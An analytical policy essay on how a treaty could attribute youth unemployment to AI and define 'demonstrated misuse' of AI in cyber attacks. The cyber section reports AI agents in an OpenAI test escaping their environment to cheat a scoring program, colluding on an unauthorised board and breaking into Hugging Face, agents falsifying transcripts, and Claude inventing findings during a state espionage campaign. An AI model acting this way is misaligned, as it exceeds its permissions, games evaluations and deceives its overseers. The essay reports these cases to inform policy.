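An inquiry into whether AI has raised a country's unemployment has to separate AI's effect from the effects of everything else that happened in the same years. Economists have been trying to do this for young Americans in office jobs since 2025 and still disagree. An official inquiry would probably find the task at least as hard, because these economists have detailed data and no treaty depends on their answer.

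The dispute centres on *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, a paper that three Stanford University economists first published in August 2025. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) now find that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in jobs exposed to AI is 19% lower than it would be if it had kept pace with other jobs.

### Comparing changes between groups

Nobody can observe what the labour market would have been like without AI, so economists estimate it using a comparison group. They measure how employment changed in jobs that AI could do and subtract the change in jobs that it mostly could not. The numbers below are invented.

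| | Before AI | After AI | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed jobs | 100 | 88 | −12 |
| Other jobs | 100 | 104 | +4 |
| Gap | | | −16 |

If AI was the only thing that affected the two groups differently, exposed jobs would also have grown to 104 without it, so AI reduced them by 16 points. But if interest rates rose in the same years and reduced exposed jobs by 6 points more than the others, AI accounts for only 10 of the 16 points. If higher rates instead reduced the other jobs by 6 points more, AI's effect is larger than the gap, at 22 points.

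This method suits a treaty because it removes the effect of any shock that hits both groups equally, as some recessions roughly do. But it assumes that AI doesn't affect employment in the comparison group. That assumption fails if young people who can't find work as programmers become nursing aides, because AI then raises employment in the comparison group. If 2 of the 4 points of growth came from such moves, and the groups are the same size, exposed jobs would have reached only 102 without AI, and the true loss is 14.

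### Which jobs count as exposed

The main exposure score in the Stanford study comes from a 2024 paper by Eloundou and colleagues. They took the tasks that make up each occupation and had GPT-4 judge whether a language model could at least halve the time each one takes without lowering its quality. An occupation's score is

β = E₁ + 0.5 × E₂,

where E₁ is the share of tasks for which the model alone is enough and E₂ is the share for which it would need extra software. An occupation with ten tasks, four of each kind and two that a model can't speed up, scores 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6.

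This score describes what AI could do, which may differ a lot from what employers use it for. *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that a credible causal test needs records of how heavily each firm or worker uses AI, before and after they adopt it.

The choice of score can also change the answer. Noahpinion's *AI and jobs, again* reports that Eckhardt and Goldschlag of the Economic Innovation Group, a think tank, tried five scores. Three showed no detectable difference in unemployment between more and less exposed workers, and the other two showed a difference of only 0.2 or 0.3 percentage points. The Stanford result is less sensitive to the choice of score, since Brynjolfsson and colleagues tried five alternatives to their main one and employment of the most exposed young workers fell by 10 to 13% with each.

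### What the payroll records contain

The data come from ADP, which runs payrolls for firms with more than 26 million American workers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues follow a fixed set of these firms, with 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees, every month from January 2021 to June 2026. Payroll data measure small groups much more precisely than surveys do; the government's monthly household survey reaches only 23 to 48 software developers aged 22 to 25.

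The team divides occupations into fifths by exposure to AI. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and grew by about 10% in the other three. If employment in the two most exposed fifths had kept pace, it would be at about 110% of its November 2022 level instead of 89%. The shortfall is therefore about 19%, since 89/110 is 0.81.

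Three findings make AI a plausible cause. Experienced workers in the same occupations show no comparable gap, but a shock to the whole occupation should have hurt them too. The falls are concentrated in occupations where people mostly have AI do tasks for them rather than use it as an aid. (The evidence on use comes from Anthropic's records of conversations with Claude, which Claude itself sorted.) And employment of exposed young workers fell most in the states that use Claude most, though those states may differ in other ways.

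The gap comes mainly from firms hiring fewer young people rather than dismissing more. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than 10% of the sample, and 57% of them were in the exposed jobs in 2022. Even if AI caused the entire 19% shortfall, the missing jobs would amount to about 1% of employment (0.10 × 0.57 × 0.19 = 0.011). If everyone affected became unemployed, the national rate would rise by about one point, half the rise that Andy Hall expects to cause a backlash. But many must have found other work, because total employment in this age group fell by only 2%.

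### Why 13%, 16% and 19% are not a trend

The headline figure has risen with each version of the study, but the last step involves a change of method.

| Data up to | Headline shortfall | Adjusted for shocks to each firm? | Unadjusted shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | 13% | Yes | 15% |
| September 2025 | 16% | Yes | Not given |
| June 2026 | 19% | No | 19% |

The adjusted estimates compare more and less exposed jobs within the same firm in the same month. If a bank loses a big client and hires fewer people of every kind, the adjustment removes that effect. The team now prefers the unadjusted figure because it is simpler and requires fewer modelling choices. The unadjusted shortfall grew from 15% to 19% in eleven months, a slower rise than readers of the headlines would expect.

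The adjusted estimate has meanwhile become weaker. Brynjolfsson and colleagues improved the way they match job titles to exposure scores and filled in missing job codes. Under the first version's rules for which firms to include, the estimate for the most exposed fifth has shrunk by more than half, to about 5%, and is no longer statistically significant. The estimate for the next fifth remained at about 12%. They report these changes in an appendix, but a treaty that had named the most exposed fifth as its indicator in 2025 would now have a serious problem, because the researchers' data cleaning would have weakened the evidence for its alarm.

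### The rival explanations

Several other shocks hit office work around the time ChatGPT was released. To test some of them as explanations, Brynjolfsson and colleagues compare occupations that are alike in other respects. The table gives the gap in employment growth between the fifths of occupations most and least exposed to AI, for workers aged 22 to 25, with 95% ranges calculated from the study's standard errors. The figures come from firms that ADP has covered since 2018.

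| Differences allowed for | Gap (points) | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| None | −18 | −25 to −11 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −18 | −26 to −10 |
| Remote work | −15 | −24 to −6 |
| Share of graduates | −9 | −19 to +1 |
| All three | −8 | −19 to +3 |

With all three adjustments, more than half of the gap disappears, and the rest could be due to chance. But the uncertainty range also includes the full unadjusted gap, so the data can't rule out a large effect.

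**Interest rates.** The Federal Reserve began raising rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared. Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026) call the AI explanation flawed, and their criticism led the Stanford team to test for the effect of interest rates. Adjusting for it makes no difference because the jobs most sensitive to interest rates, such as construction, tend to be the least exposed to AI. As in the invented example, a shock that hits those jobs hardest would make AI's effect look too small. But the test is weaker than it seems because its measure of sensitivity comes from rate changes before 2020 and mostly reflects industries that produce goods. It may therefore miss how the 2022 increases affected software firms. A better argument against interest rates as the cause is that the gap kept growing after rates peaked.

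According to ABC News' *Is AI to blame for hiring woes faced by college graduates?* (2026), the team conceded in a February follow-up paper that AI's effects might have begun as late as 2024. If so, something other than AI would have to explain much of the gap between the top and bottom fifths, which already averaged 13 points in 2024, compared with about 20 in mid-2026.

**The end of pandemic hiring.** By mid-2020, employment of young workers in the most exposed occupations had risen by 13 points relative to the least exposed. It then fell by about 30. A return to normal explains the first 13 points of that fall, which had happened by November 2022, but not the remaining 17 or so, unless firms that had overhired then hired fewer people than usual for years.

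A general hiring freeze could have a similar effect. Jobs exposed to AI often require a degree, so people tend to enter them at 22 or later. A freeze would therefore reduce employment among workers in their early twenties more in these jobs than in jobs that people enter at 18. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that they find a similar gap among workers aged 18 to 21 and in jobs that don't require a degree.

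**Tax rules for software research.** From 2022, American companies could no longer deduct the full cost of developing software in the year they paid it. Before then, a start-up that earned $1 million and spent it all on programmers owed no tax on profits. Under the new rule, it could deduct only $100,000 in the first year and owed tax on the other $900,000. This gave technology companies a reason to hire fewer programmers, but the gap remains when the team leaves out technology firms or computer occupations. In July 2025, Congress restored the immediate deduction for research done in the United States, and the gap has widened since.

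**Education.** Adjusting for the share of graduates matters most, and economists disagree about whether to do it. If employers have become warier of recent graduates because the pandemic damaged their education, that is unrelated to AI, and the adjusted figure of 9 points is better. But AI is particularly good at the kind of knowledge people learn from textbooks. If that is why graduates' job prospects have worsened, the adjustment removes part of the effect it is meant to isolate, and the unadjusted figure of 18 points is better. The payroll data can't show which explanation is right.

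### Remote work and the same equation with two answers

The strongest rival explanation is remote work. The Irish Times' *What if remote working, not AI, is to blame* (2026) explains that new employees need supervision and learn by watching experienced colleagues. Both are harder when everyone is at home. Remote work would therefore hurt young people more than older ones, and office workers more than builders, just as AI would.

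Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, examined 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. They measured how exposed each occupation was to AI and how easily it could be done remotely. When they tested each measure separately, an increase of two standard deviations predicted a fall of about five percentage points in the share of new hires who were junior. When they tested both together, the effect of remote work remained, but the AI effect shrank sharply and was often no longer statistically significant.

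Brynjolfsson and colleagues then ran that equation on ADP's records and got the opposite result. When they added remote work, the AI effect grew and the negative effect of remote work disappeared. One possible reason is that Lambert and Schindler define "junior" using a seniority label based on job titles and online profiles, while Brynjolfsson and colleagues use age.

A more basic difficulty is that jobs exposed to AI also tend to be jobs that people can do from home. Only two occupations that can be done from home are among the 20% least exposed to AI. To separate the two causes, economists have to rely on unusual cases such as bank tellers and receptionists, whose work is exposed to AI but hard to do remotely. The Stanford team finds slower employment growth for young workers in these kinds of jobs too, which is good evidence that remote work isn't the whole explanation.

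The Harvard economist David Deming points out in *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* (Forked Lightning) that the relative decline in junior hiring began in early 2022, before ChatGPT. He also suggests that remote work turned junior jobs into separate written tasks, which AI could later take over. If he is right, some jobs were lost only because of remote work and AI together, and no statistical method could divide those losses between the two.

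### What other data show

Other sources match ADP's data more closely on the direction of the change than on its size. Tucker (2026), in *You're (not) Hired*, used official records for the US Census Bureau and found that employment of workers aged 22 to 24 fell by 12% over ten quarters in the combinations of industry and state most exposed to AI. But hiring dropped immediately after ChatGPT's release, which seems too early for AI to be the cause. Only 3.7% of American firms reported using AI in September 2023, according to Employ America's *Don't blame AI for the rise in recent graduate unemployment*.

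From 2022 to 2024, the Census Bureau's large annual survey shows a gap of only about 2 points, which is within the margin of error, while ADP's records show a gap of 13. In finance, information and professional services, the two sources nearly agree, at 21 and 23 points. They differ most in education, health and public administration, where the survey shows exposed young workers doing better than others. ADP's sample has a larger share of office firms than the economy does, so a national figure based on it would probably be too high.

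Results from abroad are just as mixed. *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (Rost and Stephany, 2026) reviews research that found declines among young workers in Sweden but no statistically significant link in Germany after allowing for remote work and the recession. A study of 110 economies found that advertisements for exposed jobs fell after ChatGPT's release, but not significantly more for junior posts than for senior ones. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) reports that Humlum and Vestergaard compared workers in Denmark by whether AI was in use, not by exposure alone, and concluded that AI was not the main reason for falling employment among young workers.

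The most recent challenge is Fairlie and Wu's *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (September 2026), which examines unemployment among recent American graduates that June, July and August, when AI use at work was perhaps widespread enough to have an effect. Their unemployment rate didn't spike compared with earlier summers, or rise significantly compared with the rates for older graduates or young people without degrees. Counting people who want a job but aren't looking for one as unemployed raised the graduates' rate by nearly two percentage points but didn't change the conclusion. Fairlie and Wu did find some sign that unemployment was higher in occupations suited to remote work.

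This result and the Stanford one could both be correct. A graduate who wanted to be a programmer but works in a shop lowers employment in AI-exposed jobs without raising unemployment. Fairlie and Wu used the monthly household survey, whose small samples make modest effects hard to detect. They call their work "a useful first test" that doesn't rule out larger effects later, according to TechRadar's *New data suggests recent grads aren't being hit by AI effect*.

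Brynjolfsson told KERA News for *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026) that "AI is not the whole story, but it's part of the story." In a summary of the new version, *No Widespread Displacement* (2026), the three economists describe their results as "descriptive patterns, not causal estimates". The evidence supports Brynjolfsson's view. AI has probably reduced the hiring of young people in some office jobs, since no other explanation fits the whole pattern of age, type of use and timing, but nobody can say whether it accounts for most of the 19%.

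### Asking employers

Officials could ask employers why they cut jobs instead of relying on statistics, but the answers are unreliable because investors may welcome a company that says AI makes it more efficient and punish one that says its sales are falling. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that tallies layoff announcements, counted 1.2 million American job cuts in 2025, and employers named AI as a reason for about 55,000 of them. Catherine Thorbecke, a Bloomberg columnist, writes in The Straits Times' *China is planning for AI's job shock. America isn't* that AI has become "a convenient cover" for American cuts that may have other causes.

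Chinese employers have the opposite incentive. Courts in Hangzhou and Beijing have ruled in favor of laid-off technology workers, holding that adopting AI does not justify dismissing them, so a company there has reason to give another explanation. An agreement that relied on employers' explanations would overstate AI's role in job losses in one country and understate it in the other.

Disclosure laws are meant to make the answers more honest. In March 2025 New York State added a box to its mandatory layoff notices for employers to tick if automation contributed to the cuts. No employer ticked it in the first months. This may have been accurate, but ticking the box invites bad publicity and brings the employer no benefit. That November, Senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner introduced a bill that would require large companies to report regularly on layoffs due to AI and jobs left unfilled because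 of it. The second requirement is more useful because the Stanford gap comes from people firms never hired, whom even an honest count of layoffs would miss. But a manager who hires four trainees instead of six may not know how much AI had to do with it.

Surveys of managers can at least show what they intend. Rost and Stephany asked managers at 1,435 German firms to imagine a lasting need for extra capacity. They told one randomly chosen group that the work was standardised and the other that it was complex. Managers who were told the work was complex were 0.54 points less willing, on a five-point scale, to use AI instead of hiring a beginner. The managers also expected AI to reduce their hiring over the next two years, especially of beginners. The experiment is good evidence about which jobs are most at risk, but the forecasts are opinions, and the sample contains too many large firms to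 represent German firms as a whole.

### Usage data and the Brussels list

AI companies know more than anyone else about what people use AI for. In principle, researchers could use the companies' records to measure actual AI use in each occupation instead of relying on exposure scores. In June 2026 the European Policy Centre and the Open Markets Institute held a workshop in Brussels on how the European Union should monitor AI's effects on work. A Social Europe article about the workshop argues that AI companies should have to give researchers continuous access to these records, because the evidence on AI use now depends on what people and firms choose to report.

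Access to AI companies' usage records would help, but each company's records cover only its own customers, and what someone asked a chatbot doesn't show whether their employer then hired fewer people. If a treaty limited AI training once AI replaced too many workers, developers would also have a reason to classify use of their products as helping workers rather than replacing them, so someone else should do the classifying.

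The workshop ranked four indicators as the most important.

| Indicator | Advantage | Weakness for attribution |
|---|---|---|
| Vacancies for junior staff | Appear monthly and change before employment does | Remote work and interest rates affect them too |
| Exposure and adoption by occupation | Allow comparisons between groups | Exposure isn't use, and adoption figures are mostly self-reported |
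| Changes in firms' structure due to AI | Could reveal a missing bottom rung | Someone must already have decided that AI is the cause |
| Labour's share of GDP | Covers the whole economy | Changes slowly and has many causes |

Vacancies would be the best early warning, but AI makes job advertisements easier to write, and firms may post jobs they have little intention of filling. None of the four would establish the cause of a rise in unemployment.

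### How often would AI be to blame?

A crossed unemployment threshold says little about AI, even if AI is a serious threat to jobs. Suppose that other shocks cause a given rise in unemployment in 8% of years, that AI causes one in 4% of years, and that the two never coincide. In a hundred years the trigger goes off twelve times, four of them because of AI. The probability that AI caused any particular crossing is

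4/(8 + 4) = 1/3.

The ratio is probably worse for a two-point rise in unemployment, which other shocks have caused in about 15% of years in American history. If AI would cause such a rise in 4% of years, it would account for about one in five of the times the threshold is crossed.

Comparing exposed jobs with other jobs can improve these odds. If exposed jobs fall behind in 80% of the crossings that AI causes but only 20% of the rest, they do so in 3.2 of the four AI cases and 1.6 of the eight others. Observing this pattern then raises the probability that AI is the cause from a third to two-thirds (3.2/4.8). But if remote work, hiring freezes and interest rates produce the same pattern in half of the other cases, the probability rises only to 44% (3.2/7.2). The dispute over the Stanford study is in effect about how often other shocks produce this pattern.

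AI and a recession may well raise unemployment at the same time, since a recession gives firms a reason to replace people with software. The parties to an agreement would then need to determine how much of the rise AI caused. If unemployment rises by three percentage points and AI accounts for one of them, the rise does not cross a two-point threshold for AI-attributable unemployment.

### Three attribution rules

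A treaty could specify in advance the data, exposure score, comparison group and adjustments to use, and a statistical office would publish the result. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab already updates its figures every month on its public *Canaries dashboard*. A fixed method would be quick to apply and hard to manipulate, but it would repeat any mistake the negotiators made in choosing it. If they had set the threshold at a gap of 10 points, the decision to adjust for education would have determined whether the job losses counted as caused by AI, since the gap is 18 points without the adjustment and 9 with it. The treaty would also have to name the data source, because the same equation gives opposite results with different records.

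A fixed method can also fail as AI improves. If AI starts to take over the comparison jobs too, employment might fall to 80 in exposed jobs and 90 in comparison jobs. The gap would then be 10 points, down from 16 in the earlier example, even though far more people had lost work. The rule would fail to trigger when it was most needed, so the exposure scores would need regular updates.

An expert panel could take account of such changes and weigh evidence that nobody foresaw, but it would typically err by deciding too late or not at all. Even the committee that dates American recessions is sometimes late, and its question is much easier. A panel on AI and jobs that met today would face the same conflicting studies, and a government that wanted to avoid acting could appoint members who would call the evidence inconclusive. The agreement could require the panel to publish at least a rough probability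 that AI caused the job losses by a fixed date, so that governments could judge whether it was high enough to justify acting.

The last option is to presume that AI caused the rise unless a government shows otherwise. American law has a similar rule for some coal miners. If a miner with at least 15 years underground has a disabling lung disease, the law presumes that the mine caused it, and the employer has to prove that it did not. For AI, this rule would put the burden of proof on the governments and companies that hold the best data. It would probably cause false alarms, because two in three crossings have another cause at the odds given above, and some governments would fail to prove it in time. If the standard of proof is too low, the likely problem is missed alarms instead, since a government can nearly always point to an interest rate rise or a trade dispute.

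Which error to accept should depend on the cost of the response. If acting helps only when AI is the cause, a one-in-three chance that it is justifies any response that costs less than a third of the loss it would prevent. A joint inquiry or access to usage records easily meets that test, so a presumption that AI is the cause is enough to trigger either. A limit on training may not meet it, so an agreement could make the limit depend on the panel's finding. The panel would have to address the evidence from the fixed method first.

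## A cyber trigger: what would count as demonstrated misuse

Cyber attacks should be easier to attribute than job losses, because a break-in has a date, a victim and a culprit, and usually leaves records that investigators can examine. An alignment agreement might therefore say that restrictions begin after "demonstrated misuse" of AI in a cyber attack, without defining the term further.

"Demonstrated misuse" could mean any of three things: a test shows that an AI model can carry out an attack, a criminal or a government uses AI in a real attack, or an AI agent (a model that operates computers by itself) attacks a target that nobody gave it. All three happened between September 2025 and July 2026, so negotiators can check how the clause would have applied in each case.

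### An attack in a test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". Taking it over completely requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person about 20 hours. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model. In AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, a newer version of Mythos Preview finished 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished 3. AISI published those results on 13 May, according to Shah (2026), *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*.

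Neither result would have met a "demonstrated misuse" clause, because AISI was attacking its own network. A capability clause would have been triggered in April if it required one complete run, or on 13 May if it required the model to complete at least half of its attempts.

Ten attempts are too few for a threshold like that. A model with a 45% success rate has about a one-in-four chance of succeeding in three or fewer of ten attempts, and about the same chance of succeeding in six or more. So the two scores could have come from equally capable models, though the newer version probably was better, since it also solved a second network that the earlier one had failed to solve. The agreement would also have to fix how much computing a model may use during the test. AISI found that results were still improving at the largest amount it allowed, so a government could keep its own company's model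 under the threshold by testing it with less computing.

The simulated network was an easy target because it had no defenders, setting off an alarm carried no penalty, and the attacker started with access to the network. AISI therefore can't say whether Mythos Preview could break into a well-defended company. The value of a capability clause as an early warning depends on how much time it gives. In later tests, AISI found that an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run without the developer's safeguards, trailed the best models by 4 to 7 months on cyber tasks. A government that acted in April 2026 could have expected a freely available equivalent between August and November.

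### Spies using Claude

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed that hackers were using Claude Code, its programming agent, to break into other organisations' computers. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The hackers targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and got into a handful. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. The hackers had to check Claude's results because it overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, for example by claiming to have passwords that didn't work.

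Some outside experts thought that Anthropic's estimate inflated the AI's share and played down the human part, according to TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked*. The researcher Michał Woźniak called the attack sophisticated automation rather than intelligence, according to *IAs podem derrubar a internet?* (2025) in the Brazilian business magazine Exame. How much Claude did matters only if the clause sets a minimum share, but the dispute is hard to settle because Anthropic's report names no victims and gives no technical traces that other defenders could compare with their own records. A treaty body would therefore have needed access to the company's logs.

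This campaign would have triggered a "demonstrated misuse" clause. Anthropic knew of the operation in mid-September, spent ten days mapping it and published its report in November. Unless the agreement required companies to report such cases privately, other governments could not have acted for about two months. The campaign also came seven months before any model finished AISI's network, so a capability clause based on that test would not yet have been triggered.

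### An attack that nobody ordered

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, announced that an intruder had broken into part of its systems. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) concluded that an AI agent had carried out the attack from start to finish. The company did not know which model the attacker had used, but suggested either a commercial model whose safeguards someone had defeated or an open-weight model without safeguards. Both guesses imply a human attacker.

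Five days later, OpenAI (2026) admitted that its models were responsible. It had been testing their hacking ability internally, with reduced safeguards, when they left the test environment to look for a way to cheat. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that OpenAI found out when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so.

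The fullest accounts appeared on 26 August. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the agents as taking "dangerous actions that no human directed". METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with a researcher from the nonprofit Redwood Research, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board that OpenAI had not authorised. About 700 of them joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the test's scoring program worked.

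METR's account deserves more trust than OpenAI's because METR had less to lose, but METR did not conduct a full outside inquiry. Its three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and looked mostly at a single week. OpenAI chose the dates and could remove non-public information, though METR says any important removals are noted in the report.

On 16 July, a panel applying a "demonstrated misuse" clause would probably have blamed an unknown criminal and declared the threshold crossed. After 21 July, OpenAI's lawyers could have argued that nobody had misused anything, because OpenAI had told its models to hack only the software in the test and no person had chosen Hugging Face as a target. A clause meant to cover such cases should depend on whether anyone with authority over the target had permitted the attack, not on what the developer intended.

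| Event | Would "demonstrated misuse" have gone off? | When someone first knew enough | When the public knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's test | No, but a capability clause would have | April 2026 | April 2026 |
| Espionage campaign | Yes | Mid-September 2025 | November 2025 |
| Hugging Face intrusion | Open to dispute | 20 July 2026 | 21 July 2026 |

Broader wording has the opposite problem, because minor cases are common. Anthropic banned 832 accounts for breaking its rules on cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, or about two a day. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026, one of which, CyberScoop reports, was a Russian-aligned espionage campaign against more than 20 organisations. Among agents, METR has recorded 44 cases in which models from leading AI companies escaped from tests,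 invented results or did things their users did not want, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. If every such case counted, the threshold would be crossed the day the agreement took effect. The clause therefore needs a measure of an attack's severity.

### Money, services, victims and the AI's share

A cyber trigger could plausibly measure the money lost, the critical services interrupted, the number of victims or the share of the work that AI did. The table applies these four measures to the two real AI attacks and to two events that did far more damage: NotPetya, a destructive program that spread from Ukraine around the world in 2017, and a series of American network failures in November 2026.

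| Event | Money lost | Critical services interrupted | Victims | AI's share of the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NotPetya, 2017 | About $10 billion | Ports, hospitals, banks | Organisations in more than 60 countries | None |
| Espionage campaign, 2025 | Unknown | None reported | A handful of organisations | 80–90%, by Anthropic's estimate |
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | Unknown | None reported | One company and a few accounts elsewhere | Nearly all |
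| US outages, November 2026 | Billions of dollars | Air traffic control, banking, email | Millions of travellers and customers | None found in the failures themselves |

Financial loss is the easiest measure to write into a treaty but one of the slowest to apply, because companies take months to add up their losses and may exaggerate them to insurers or hide them from shareholders. A financial threshold would also miss most espionage, because stolen secrets have no market price. Interruptions to services, such as grounded flights, can be observed much sooner. But they look the same whether an attacker, a storm or a bad cable caused them.

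A trigger based on the number of victims would give a power company the same weight as a home computer. The WannaCry ransomware infected more computers than NotPetya, yet NotPetya is generally thought to have cost more. Negotiators could limit the count to organisations on an agreed list of critical operators, but they would then have to decide whether AI platforms such as Hugging Face belong on it.

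The AI's share is the only one of the four that is specific to AI, and it depends on what one counts. In an intrusion that Anthropic describes, Claude worked for one to four hours and the human operator for two to ten minutes. Claude did about 96% of the work if measured by time, but none if measured by the decisions to pick the target and to go ahead with the attack. Whether the intrusion crossed a 50% threshold would therefore depend on a definition that has nothing to do with the danger.

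None of the four events involved both great damage and AI doing a large share of the work. A clause that required both, say $10 billion in damage and most of the work done by AI, would have produced no false alarms since 2017, but no warning either. By the time it was triggered, governments might not need it. Wesley Holliday, a philosopher who has co-written a proposal for a ten-year pause in training, told Nautilus that policymakers' views of what is reasonable could change rapidly if attacks crippled critical infrastructure.

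A more useful threshold would measure how much control an AI-driven attacker gained. OpenAI's agents obtained administrator-level control in several of Hugging Face's computer clusters, although the public noticed almost nothing. If a treaty set the threshold at that level of control over any system on the agreed list, a near miss could trigger it. Investigators can usually tell from the victim's records whether an attacker gained that control, without waiting for an estimate of the losses.

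### Eight months to blame Russia for NotPetya

The NotPetya malware struck on 27 June 2017. It entered Ukrainian companies through an update to a popular accounting program, then spread to firms such as the shipping company Maersk and the drug maker Merck. It looked like ransomware, but it destroyed data and left victims no practical way to recover it. Specialists recognised within days that its real purpose was not extortion.

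Ukraine's security service blamed Russia on 1 July, but Ukraine was at war with Russian-backed forces, and other governments did not join the accusation at the time. Britain and the United States publicly accused the Russian military on 15 February 2018, 233 days after the attack. American prosecutors charged six officers of Russian military intelligence in October 2020. Russia has always denied responsibility.

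Part of the delay was technical. Investigators compare an attack's code and servers with those from earlier attacks, but attackers can imitate one another. The hackers who disrupted the 2018 Winter Olympics left traces pointing to North Korea, but the same American indictment later named Russian officers. The rest was political. A government may be sure in private long before it can accuse anyone without exposing its spies, and it usually wants allies to join in. Even a public accusation may not satisfy those who stand to lose money. Merck's insurers refused to pay for the damage, arguing that NotPetya was an act of war, and the last of that dispute was settled only in January 2024. A company facing a halt to its AI training would have at least as much reason to go to court.

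AI's role is even harder to prove, because a finished attack may contain no sign of who or what planned it. Hugging Face could recognise an AI agent from the pattern of thousands of rapid actions but could not tell which model it was. In both real AI attacks, the proof came from the developer's own logs. An attacker who runs an open-weight model on private machines leaves no such logs with anyone else, so a clause that depended on them would encourage attackers to switch to those models. Logs can also be wrong. METR found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated.

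Investigators can also no longer treat great skill as a sign that a government was involved. Anthropic's September report, as CyberScoop describes it, concludes that AI has erased the skill advantage of state hackers over lone criminals. But AI can also speed up an investigation. Hugging Face used it to reconstruct more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. Safeguards on commercial models blocked the company's requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so it ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model, on its own computers. Any treaty body that investigates attacks would need to arrange access to suitable models beforehand.

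An agreement can avoid much of this delay if its trigger doesn't depend on naming the culprit. Specialists knew on the first day that NotPetya was an attack, and Hugging Face knew that an AI agent had attacked it before it had any idea whose agent it was. Restraints on AI depend mainly on whether an attack happened and whether an AI carried it out. Sanctions against a state do require knowing who was responsible, but an alignment agreement could leave those to other treaties.

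### The outages of November 2026

In mid-November 2026, several large American networks failed within six days, and many people suspected an AI attack. Most of the details below come from UA.News' *Widespread Disruptions in the U.S. and the “Cyberapocalypse” on November 17* and Protos' *A bad week for critical infrastructure* (2026).

| Date | What failed | Explanation given |
|---|---|---|
| 12 November | Microsoft's email and office services, for nearly a day | A software bug from July, rerouted traffic and reduced server capacity |
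| 13 November | Communications between air traffic control centres; airlines cancelled about 12,500 flights that day | Network equipment, with a newly installed router as the main suspect |
| 16 November | Payments and accounts at JPMorgan Chase | A software bug |
| 17 November | Apple's online services | A software update |
| 17 November | The National Security Agency's internal classified network | Scheduled maintenance |

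Microsoft said on 16 November that it had found no evidence of a cyber attack or AI interference. The Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, also ruled out an attack and blamed the failures on institutions patching and upgrading old systems, according to the L.A. Times' *‘It’s not fine’* (2026). The Guardian's *Wave of global tech outages fuels online cyber-attack conspiracy fears* (2026) called the failures coincidental glitches. By then people in the United States and Britain had been panic-buying generators.

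These explanations are plausible, but they come mostly from the organisations whose systems failed. Herbert Lin, a cyber policy scholar at Stanford University, thought a common cause very unlikely but would not rule it out, and other experts wanted a thorough investigation. The Homeland Security Secretary said there was "98% certainty" that there had been no attack. *Ba sự cố liên tiếp làm rung chuyển hạ tầng số Mỹ*, an article on the Vietnamese news site Kiến Thức, points out that this was an official's opinion and could not replace an investigation.

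One executive told the L.A. Times that coincidence across so many systems was "statistically improbable". That depends on how many failures are normal. If outages occur independently, at an average rate of λ a week, the chance of six or more in a given week is

1 − e^(−λ) × (1 + λ + λ²/2 + λ³/6 + λ⁴/24 + λ⁵/120).

If notable outages occur independently at an average rate of one a week, the chance of six or more in a given week is about 0.06%, and the chance of at least one such week in a year is about 3%. At two outages a week, the yearly chance rises to 58%. The normal rate is uncertain because reporters ignore small outages until a large one makes them interesting. Protos' list of one week's outages, for example, includes an hour's trouble with the National Weather Service's website. A cluster of failures is therefore weak evidence of an attack.

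A trigger based only on interrupted services would have caused a false alarm on 13 November, when the authorities stopped departures across the country for almost five hours. A trigger based on financial losses would have done the same, since the Transportation Secretary put the cost of the flight disruption in the billions. A rule that gave investigators a week to confirm an attack would probably have prevented both false alarms. Another reason to wait is that the first explanation may be wrong. In November 2025, days after Anthropic's espionage report, a failure at the internet company Cloudflare took many websites offline. Cloudflare at first noticed a spike in unusual traffic, but later traced the failure to a faulty internal file.

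AI may still have contributed to the outages of 2026. Senator Mark Warner argued that AI now finds so many software flaws that companies are under enormous pressure to fix them at once. The Cato Institute's *Why We Shouldn't Rush to Blame AI for All Those Recent Outages* accepts that rushed fixes caused the failures at the banks and the National Security Agency, but argues that finding the flaws may have prevented something worse. If both are right, some of the outages would not have happened without AI, and a rule covering everything "caused by AI" would include them. If that rule led to restraints on AI, the flaws might stay in place for attackers to find. A cyber clause should count only cases in which an AI system took part in the intrusion itself.

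### Would states with hackers sign?

The governments whose consent matters most carry out cyber operations themselves. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* links the cases in Anthropic's September report to China, Russia, Iran and Yemen. The United States has its own large hacking agencies. None of these governments has an obvious reason to accept a trigger that its own spies could set off, especially if the response would restrain its own companies.

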